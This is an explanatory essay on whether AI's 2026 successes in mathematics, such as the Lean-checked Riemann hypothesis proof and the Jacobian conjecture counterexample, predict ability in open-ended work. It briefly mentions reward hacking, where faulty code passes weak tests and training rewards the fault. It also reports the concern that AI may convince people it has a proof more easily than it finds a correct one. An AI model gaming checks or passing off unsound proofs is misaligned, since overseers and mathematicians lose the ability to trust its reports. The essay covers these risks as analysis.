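# Does AI progress in mathematics carry over to open-ended intellectual work?

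## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to prove theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Mathematics differs from most intellectual work in that a computer can check whether a proof is correct. No program can establish whether a historian has understood the causes of a war, whether a strategist's plan is wise or whether a novel is good. People therefore disagree about how well the successes in mathematics predict AI's ability in history, strategy or fiction.

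A few days after the announcement, the journalist Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, described two ways to interpret the news. The proof may be a sign that AI is close to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond that of humans. Or the kind of intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the same models might still "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast". Williams did not choose between the two, and the proof alone gives little reason to prefer either. What the proof does establish depends on how a computer checks a proof and how an AI model learns to write one.

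### Proofs and proof assistants

A proof is an argument that starts from statements mathematicians already accept and reaches a new statement by logical steps. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is even because it is twice a whole number. This covers every pair of even numbers, which checking examples could never do. Proofs in research papers can run to hundreds of pages and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. When someone announces an important proof, other mathematicians usually need months to verify it, as Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

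A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof once someone has written it in a formal language, a notation as strict as a programming language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". The proof assistant mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Every proof in Lean must pass a check by a small program called the kernel. Because the kernel could contain a bug, Lean's developers recommend running several separately written checkers on the same proof, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

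For a long time the obstacle was the labour of writing proofs in this form. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI now does much of the translation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) estimates that ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that an AI model had formalised his own papers correctly.

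He still had to check that the file stated the theorem people had in mind, because the kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version about all "natural numbers" looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. A slip that turned a hard statement into an easy one would be worse, since a proof of the easy one would pass. Buzzard also counted about 38 cases, among 290 results that the AI company OpenAI had published with Lean code, where the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

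With the Riemann hypothesis this danger was small, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code prove exactly that statement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody had to read the code. The MIT mathematician Drew Sutherland logged the checks as they finished, and one independent checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

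### How a language model learns to do mathematics

Claude and its competitors are language models, programs that use a very large number of adjustable numerical settings to compute which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and shifts the settings slightly to make that word more probable. After a great many repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text plausibly. At this point it is imitating text, which has a limit in mathematics because published proofs seldom record the failed attempts that came before them.

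The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the technique, rests on the observation that people often cannot demonstrate the right path to an answer but can check the answer. Suppose the answer to a problem is 17. The model writes out, say, sixteen solutions, and a short program gives each one a reward of 1 if it ends in 17 and 0 if it does not. Training then makes the lines of reasoning that ended in 17 a little more probable and the others a little less. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the procedure looks for the settings that make the following quantity as large as possible:

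average of verify(y, a) − β × D

Here y is the model's solution, a is the known answer, and verify is the reward. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version of itself, and β sets how much that drift counts. The first term trains the model towards correct answers, and the second keeps it close to what it had already learnt.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called this kind of training the main new stage of 2025. Models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps and go back over their work, although nobody had shown them how.

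Mathematics suits the method because problems with known answers are plentiful and a computer can mark an attempt almost instantly. Marking still takes some care, since a model may write 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends combining exact matching with algebraic simplification. With a proof assistant, developers can reward a whole proof instead of a final number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the other areas where an automatic check exists: computer code, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games with a winner. Historians do look up facts, but little else on that list resembles their work or a novelist's. Even in the listed areas a check can be wrong. For example, faulty code may pass weak tests, and training then rewards the fault.

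### From checkable to open-ended work

Work is checkable if a procedure can determine reliably and with little effort whether it is correct. Open-ended work has no fixed goal, or no agreed test of success, so someone must judge what is worth doing and whether the result is good. Most real work lies between the two. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Wei lists five properties that make a task more checkable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely matches the solution's true quality, and the check can rank solutions by quality.

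A formal proof has all of these except the last, since a proof is either valid or not. Computer code with a set of tests comes close. The tests run in seconds, but they cover only the cases that someone thought of, and they do not measure whether anybody will want the program. A laboratory prediction, such as that a compound will bind to a certain protein, is harder to check. It is either true or false, but testing it takes weeks and money, and the measurement may mislead. Wei's own example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to assess. A policy essay on, say, whether a country should raise its retirement age is near the open-ended end. A patient reader can verify its figures, though Wei notes that this may take longer than writing the essay did. No procedure settles whether the essay gives the right weight to the interests of the young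 against those of the old, and two competent readers may disagree without either having made a mistake.

A task's place on this scale has little to do with its difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis remained unresolved for more than 150 years, but the check took a day. A task can also become more checkable when someone writes an answer key or a thorough set of tests for it, and Lean has made long proofs more checkable.

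Wei concludes that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He calls this "verifier's law" and expects models to become much better at verifiable tasks than at others. As a rule of thumb it fits the record well, but partly because of which benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) become popular. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and he notes that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore give little idea of how models do on tasks with no easy check.

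### The open-ended part of mathematics

Not all mathematical work is easy to check. A proof assistant can check a proof of a statement that someone has chosen, but not whether the statement is worth proving or which concepts would make a subject easier to think about. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Akshay Venkatesh says that there are infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of mathematics and that human values govern the choice.

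In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use again. In the past the two went together, because nobody could write a very long correct proof without understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now supply a correct proof that no person understands, which De Toffoli and Duede would call an answer to the problem but not a "solution". Someone who cares only whether a theorem is true can ignore this distinction, but it is harder to dismiss their further claim that solving problems is only part of mathematics, which also includes inventing concepts, asking new questions and connecting distant areas. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, similarly distinguishes progress as working through a checklist of famous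 problems from progress as something inherently open-ended.

Even searching for a proof takes judgement, because a mathematician has to sense whether an approach is making progress. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers calls this having a nose. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August 2026 after OpenAI had solved ten major problems at once, Gowers (2026) still doubted that language models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, their speed would have produced many more results. He expected this assessment to become outdated quickly.

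Mathematics can offer some evidence about open-ended work because choosing which theorems to prove is itself open-ended. If models kept proving theorems but got no better at choosing them, that would be a reason to doubt that their progress carries over to fields where choosing what to work on is most of the job.

### Three meanings of "carry over"

People who ask whether AI progress in mathematics will carry over to other work may be asking about any of three claims. The first is that the ability carries over, meaning that the same model that does mathematics well also does other work well. The second is that the method carries over, meaning that the training and search techniques that succeeded in mathematics also succeed in other fields when developers apply them there. The third is that success in mathematics is a sign of a general intelligence that will show in other work too. Any one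 of these could be true while the other two are false.

In one case, an AI method has already carried over to a new field, although the skill it first produced did not. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, learnt chess and Go by playing against itself. Its skill at Go was no use for anything else, and winning at Go turned out to be poor evidence of general intelligence. But Google DeepMind (2024) combined the AlphaZero algorithm with a language model and used it to prove statements in Lean. The resulting program, AlphaProof, was part of an entry that scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

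The ability could carry over alone. A model might prove theorems and also write good essays because its developers taught it the two skills separately, using reinforcement learning for theorems and, after that failed on essays, imitation of good writers. If other models with equal skill at mathematics wrote badly, we couldn't judge a model's prose from its mathematics, even though this model is good at both.

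Success in mathematics could also be a sign of general ability while the other two claims are false, at least for now. A model might have a broad intelligence that shows in mathematics but not in history, because it cannot read the archives that hold the historian's evidence. Training it on automatically marked history essays would not help either if the marks were poor. Its mathematics would still be good evidence of what it could do with access to the archives.

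These distinctions help in reading company announcements. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The company stressed that the model was general-purpose and that "a system trained specifically for mathematics" had not been needed. It added that the skills involved, such as keeping a complicated argument coherent, would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. OpenAI is therefore claiming that the ability carries over, and it sells the models. A general-purpose model may still have been trained on a great deal of mathematics. In the same announcement, OpenAI left the choice of problems to people.

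### Why many people expect it to carry over

Sutherland, whose log of the Riemann checks appears above, told The Washington Post for *This may be the first academic profession* that he thinks some AI companies chose mathematics because it is "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". He expects them to apply the same systems to other fields, and wondered whether mathematicians were simply the first to be affected. The assumption that mathematics is such a proxy is common. Yates calls mathematics arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours, and *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on AlphaProof, presents it as the epitome of complex reasoning.

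Sutherland's remark explains why companies might work on mathematics, but it does not show that mathematics is a good proxy for other intellectual work. Among people it may well be one, since someone who can do research mathematics can usually learn to do many other demanding things. This link has failed for machines before. Pocket calculators do arithmetic better than any accountant but cannot do anything else an accountant does. Language models are far more general than calculators, so the comparison is limited. But Wei's law suggests another explanation, that AI succeeded early in mathematics because mathematics is checkable. If Sutherland is right, AI should soon make similar progress in other hard intellectual work, whereas if checkability was the main reason, progress should be slower wherever good checks are missing. Both accounts predict what happened in mathematics, so evidence that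 separates them has to come from other fields or from the open-ended part of mathematics.

The solved problems can show how far models get when a reliable check exists, and how much people contributed by choosing the problem and steering the work. They are weak evidence about typical performance because failed attempts mostly go unreported. Mathematicians who work with the models can name abilities that still seem to be missing, though their observations become outdated with each new model. Controlled tests on unpublished problems count failures as well as successes. Training experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, since researchers can train a model on checkable problems alone and then measure it on something else, but they can often afford this only with small models. Results in science, software, writing and the professions bear most directly on the question, but they are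 only as trustworthy as whoever judged the work. Forecasts show what informed people expect, and the accuracy of their earlier forecasts helps show how far to rely on them.

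## What AI has solved in mathematics, and how

In mid-2025 AI models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later they were solving problems that professional mathematicians had worked on for decades. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) uses Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025 about three were solved a year, none with AI, while in 2026 13 were solved, all with AI.

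The count shows how abruptly things changed, but "with AI" can mean that a model did everything or that it helped a person who had most of the ideas. We have to look at individual cases to tell these apart. The table lists the best-known results of 2026.

| Date | Problem | Result | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture (geometry) | False | Example |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture (algebra) | False in three or more dimensions | Example |
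| 1 August | Ten open problems in several fields | Solved, or substantially advanced | Both kinds |
| September | Navier–Stokes equations (fluid motion) | Solutions can break down if an external force acts on the fluid | Example |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (prime numbers) | True | General argument |
| 23 November | VP versus VNP (theory of computation) | The two classes differ | General argument |
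| 4 December | Smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions (topology) | False | Example |

The last column matters for judging what the AI did. One counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture that something is true in every case, and readers only have to verify that counterexample, whereas a general argument has to cover every case.

VP versus VNP is about whether the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, takes vastly more arithmetic than the better-known determinant. Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that it does, with versions in Lean, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog in November. The December result, by an internal OpenAI model, established that there are "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported that the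 main theorem has a Lean proof.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. In the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, every point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives steps in eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all these distances 1. Other numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in still more ways, and choosing them well gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most experts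 agreed.

OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number that does not shrink. Nine mathematicians who examined the proof for OpenAI published a simplified version with their comments (Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*). We can treat the points of Erdős's grid as the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theory, the study of such number systems, supplies larger ones, in which it takes 2f whole numbers to specify one element instead of two. The model's construction takes a region of fixed size in such a system, projects its elements onto the plane, and lets f grow. The result has at most Aᶠ points and, roughly, at least Bᶠ pairs at unit distance, where A and B do not depend on f and B is larger than A. It follows that

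number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(log B / log A)

and the exponent stays above 1 by the same amount however many points there are. The hard part is to make B larger than A, which requires a great many elements of length exactly 1. Results that Golod and Shafarevich published in the 1960s guarantee that suitable number systems exist. In the simplified proof the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised δ to 0.014.

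People chose the problem only as part of a collection of Erdős problems on which OpenAI was testing the model. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, quickly convinced himself that it was correct. A computer has since checked a 14,831-line version in Lean, which assumes two earlier theorems without proof (*Beyond the Library*, 2026).

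None of the tools was new. Mathematicians had already used infinite sequences of number systems to build codes and to pack spheres. The new step was to let f grow in this problem. According to Sawin, people had missed it because the natural calculation with any fixed number system gives back Erdős's own bound, so nothing suggests that a larger system would help. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting f grow, but found the idea "very scary" because it often fails and takes a long time to test. He thinks AI may have an edge because it can work longer on such unpromising ideas without being overwhelmed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

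Gowers, another of the nine, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. But he was relieved that it contained a counterexample and not a proof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things. Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist in the group, believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the model's. She may be right, but nobody had assembled them to look, and most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove Erdős right.

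The model's decision to go against the experts is the part of this case most relevant to open-ended work. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that the model spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. He attributes this to a mix of good intuition, willingness to try approaches that were unlikely to work, and a predisposition towards constructions. Good intuition about which side of a question to attack would be useful to any researcher. But a predisposition towards constructions would have helped here even if the model had no sense that this conjecture was doubtful, and we can't tell the two apart from a single success.

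The result also led to the disproof of another of Erdős's conjectures, the sum-product conjecture, for real numbers. A group of four that included Sawin and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, disproved it using related techniques.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves points by formulas that use only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) can be undone by subtracting y² from the first coordinate. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map keeps nearby points distinct, but it might still send two distant points to the same place. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere never sends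 two points to the same place, and can always be undone by another polynomial map.

On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. His map has three variables and a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place. The formula fits in a single post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. It refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open. Anyone with computer algebra software could confirm it by computing the determinant and substituting the three points. By the next day it had passed a check in Lean, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had independently verified it in Isabelle, another proof assistant. They note that Alpöge's announcement credits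 Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with prompting the question, and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

Checking that a formula works does not show why it works. Mathew told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that people could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Mathematicians found explanations within days, partly with AI. On 20 July Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric interpretation, and *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) later gave a version that does not depend on a choice of coordinates. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog on 21 July. Two days later David Speyer showed that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve in the plane.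 Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, then used the construction to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two, including maps that merge as many points as one likes. Gao had the main idea himself, and Claude helped with the proofs and the writing.

Arno van den Essen, who had written a book on the conjecture in 2000, published a simpler derivation of the counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). In hindsight, people who knew where to look could have found it, but most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few had much reason to look there.

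At the time, Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. That weakness was real, and the Riemann proof followed four months later.

### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents them as a selection, each of which solves or substantially advances a long-standing open problem. One gives better upper limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. Astra also answered a central question about groups, the sets of operations mathematicians use to study symmetry. It constructed a group that is not "sofic", which means that simpler finite objects cannot approximate it in a particular way. Other results determine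 the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes in every dimension and set new lower limits on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent of a matrix. The non-sofic group is an example, but the sphere-packing and permanent results are general arguments, so by August AI was doing more than finding counterexamples.

OpenAI says the tokens used to find the ten solutions (the text the model processed and produced) cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 a problem. Willison (2026) reported $2,000 for each problem, but OpenAI gives that figure for all ten. OpenAI states that its system generated the mathematical arguments. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

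Experts who read the 250 pages found some of the ideas less new than OpenAI had suggested. OpenAI had originally announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as original, which Miller considers plagiarism. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the non-sofic group until he read the proof as he would read a human's. He and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed its announcement and said it would make small updates to the paper.

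The complaints about credit and the size of the advance do not affect the truth of the theorems, and before August nobody had combined the two papers to settle the question about groups. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Much good human mathematics also combines known ideas that nobody had thought to combine. If this is mostly what Astra does, the ability should be useful wherever the pieces of an answer are scattered across publications, as they are in much of scholarship. Outside mathematics, though, there is often no check that would expose a wrong combination.

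### Two Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. One of the unsolved problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether the equations can lead to infinite values, which no real fluid could reach.

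In September OpenAI proved that the equations can break down in this way when an external force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official problem statement allows such a force in the versions that ask for a breakdown, so the force alone does not disqualify the result. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, proved that a breakdown can also happen without an external force, which Pagel calls the stronger result. Both are proofs by example, since one flow that breaks down is enough.

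Proving the Riemann hypothesis required a general argument. A known formula approximates the number of primes below a large number x, and the hypothesis limits the error to roughly the square root of x, the best possible limit. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the primes are distributed. He proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Alpöge and Claude proved this and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for instance, how many primes end in 3 and how many in 7.

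*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's four-page note on how the proof came about. The note starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. There the task comes down to showing that an equation has few solutions. Stepanov's method constructs an auxiliary polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, in the sense that x³ is zero three times over at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Repeated zeros of a polynomial are easy to detect by differentiating it. Whole numbers cannot be differentiated, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the primes.

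Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about "Stepanov determinants", and ends on 16 November. He writes that he set the direction by choosing to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of them new, and that he found the right situation in the real problem to correspond to that setting. From that point, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out Claude's replacement for repeated zeros, a chain of "theta lifts", which are operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into one with another kind. Each link in the chain imitates one repetition of a zero, and studying the primes up to X takes about √X links. Alpöge expects that number alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

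If this account is accurate, a person did much of the open-ended work by choosing the problem and the setting in which to attack it, while Claude had the decisive technical idea and did most of what followed. The account is one participant's recollection. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he published the account the day after the company's stock-market debut, a coincidence he mentions while rejecting the cynical interpretation. He gives Claude a great deal of credit but says he made the strategic decisions himself, and an outsider cannot tell whether Claude would have found the same direction without him. In an earlier attempt, which Anthropic reported in August, Claude did not resolve the hypothesis but found a new partial result, which Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another of the company's mathematicians, then examined.

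The proof consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with no explanatory comments. In their joint statement of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities explained why they had full confidence in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. The checkers ran on an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

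Some checks were still running on 22 November, including one that Buzzard was waiting for (Maier (2026), *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A day later it had passed every check, including those by all six kernels that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran on it (Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

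Understanding the proof is taking much longer than checking it did. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. Bloom said this length surprised him more than the claim of a proof. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, is the most detailed so far and had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from 13 statements, but it does not prove any of them outright and takes some of its inputs from the Lean code. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler. Mathematicians took days to explain the Jacobian counterexample, which fits in one post, but this proof is so long that a similarly quick explanation is unlikely.

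For the same reason, nobody can yet say how original the proof is. Alpöge's note lists ingredients from across number theory and traces the central idea to a known method. The proof might be an enormous recombination of existing techniques, or it might contain a new idea among them. Pagel thinks the code almost certainly contains new connections between fields, but no one knows where they are.

### Failed attempts and forgotten solutions

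Each of these cases came to public attention because it succeeded. OpenAI chose the ten results it published in August, and Willison noted that the company had not revealed how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. Wood raised the same objection to the unit distance result in May, writing that the announcement does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Litt observes that the best autonomous work has come from running models through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. A model that solves one problem out of several hundred may have found the one that happened to suit it, unlike a mathematician who solves a single problem after years of work on it.

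Two teams at Google DeepMind did publish their failures, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In January 2026, a team led by the company reported that its model Gemini had solved four of 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's website. In May, a second team reported that its most capable agent had solved nine of 353, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost of each attempt, each solution cost around $10,000, including the failures. OpenAI's August figure of about $200 per solution leaves out whatever the company spent on problems that Astra did not solve, so we can't tell from these two figures how much cheaper such work became over the summer. Both success rates also predate Astra, and the May team tried only problems already written in formal language.

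The January study also found old, forgotten solutions to nine problems on the list, more than twice as many as the model solved itself. It is easy to mistake such a solution for a discovery, because a model that has read a great deal of mathematics may reproduce a forgotten argument without anyone recognising it. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, ran into this on Christmas morning in 2025. Barreto announced in good faith that a language model had autonomously solved Erdős problem 333, a question about sums of sets of whole numbers, and believed it was the first such case. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper.

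Barreto and Price kept working with publicly available models, and their later work is some of the better evidence that AI can find new approaches. Price, who left university without a degree, asks a chatbot for a proof, gives the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise, and repeats this until the proof seems to hold. He doesn't know enough mathematics to check the proof himself, so he and Barreto look for experts who can. One result was a solution to Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Barreto and Price published it in May in a paper with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others. Mathematicians praised the short proof as elegant and unlike earlier attempts.

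The praise matters because it came from people who knew what others had tried. A proof that departs from earlier attempts is not a copy of them, although its ingredients may come from other parts of mathematics, as they did in the unit distance case. Barreto and Price also contributed more than the finished proof shows. They had noticed that a model made little headway when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their requests to make the problem seem easier than it was. Their wording supplied the confidence that a researcher working alone has to find elsewhere.

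Bloom had expected most of the new solutions to come from the companies' stronger internal models, but until May most came from hobbyists and students. He also sees failures that never reach a journal. People without much training now post papers of 100 or 200 pages in which AI has written and checked the proof, and which no human has read. Wood thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. A formal proof in Lean removes much of this danger, but in fields without a proof assistant, a person would have to read every such paper.

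AI's success on the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a lucky choice from a long list of problems. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people could reasonably suspect AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that this was the one they had most often named in advance as a warning sign. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because people fixed on the target long before any model could reach it. The failed attempt that Anthropic reported in August does not weaken it, since one success is enough to solve a problem. Yudkowsky concludes that the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI itself, but he makes no such prediction for work that cannot be tested.

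## Gowers's argument about judging which approaches are promising

Yudkowsky's prediction covers work whose results someone can test. But before mathematicians have anything to test, they have to decide which approach to pursue and when to drop it. In blog posts from May and August 2026, Gowers considered whether language models can do this. AI results that had made him raise his estimate of the models prompted each post.

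### The May experiment

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes giving OpenAI's model some questions from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. One concerned how many different sums you get by adding every pair in a set of k whole numbers, including each number to itself. The set {1, 2, 3} gives five different sums and {1, 2, 4} gives six. Nathanson had shown that every possible count of sums arises from some set of k numbers no larger than 2ᵏ − 1, and he asked whether smaller numbers would do. In 17 minutes the model found a construction in which the largest number grows only like k², the slowest growth possible. For k = 30, that lowers the limit from about a billion to a small multiple of 900.

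The improvement came from changing one part of Nathanson's argument. The argument in effect used powers of 2, whose pairwise sums are all different. Mathematicians already knew of much more compact sets with that property, and the model used one of them instead.

Gowers then asked about sums of h numbers at a time, where Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a bound that grew exponentially with k. Rajagopal judged the model's first improvement routine. Its next one reduced the bound to a polynomial, which grows only like a fixed power of k. He called the idea behind it original and clever, the sort he would be proud to find after a week or two. Rajagopal had built his sets from series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which four copies of one number add up to the next. These coincidences are useful, but the numbers get large very quickly. The model started with much smaller numbers that have no such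 coincidences, then added each number's quadruple to the set. This recreates about half of the useful coincidences and keeps every number small.

Gowers compares the result, which took under two hours, to a reasonable chapter of a PhD in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. He says his own mathematical input was zero. Rajagopal did contribute mathematically. He writes that he asked the model, through Gowers, whether small sets could imitate his series, without knowing if it was possible. The model found the answer, but Rajagopal had helped to pick the question, using his knowledge of where the old argument was wasteful.

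Gowers did not know how far all this applied to other areas of mathematics. He wrote that people in combinatorics start with a question and reason back from it, while people in other areas more often start with a circle of ideas and see where it leads, which requires a sense of which observations are interesting. He could not say how good large language models (LLMs) would be at this. Others understandably apply the remark more widely, since a historian reading through an archive also starts with a circle of ideas, but Gowers was writing only about mathematics.

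### Examples, counterexamples and theorems

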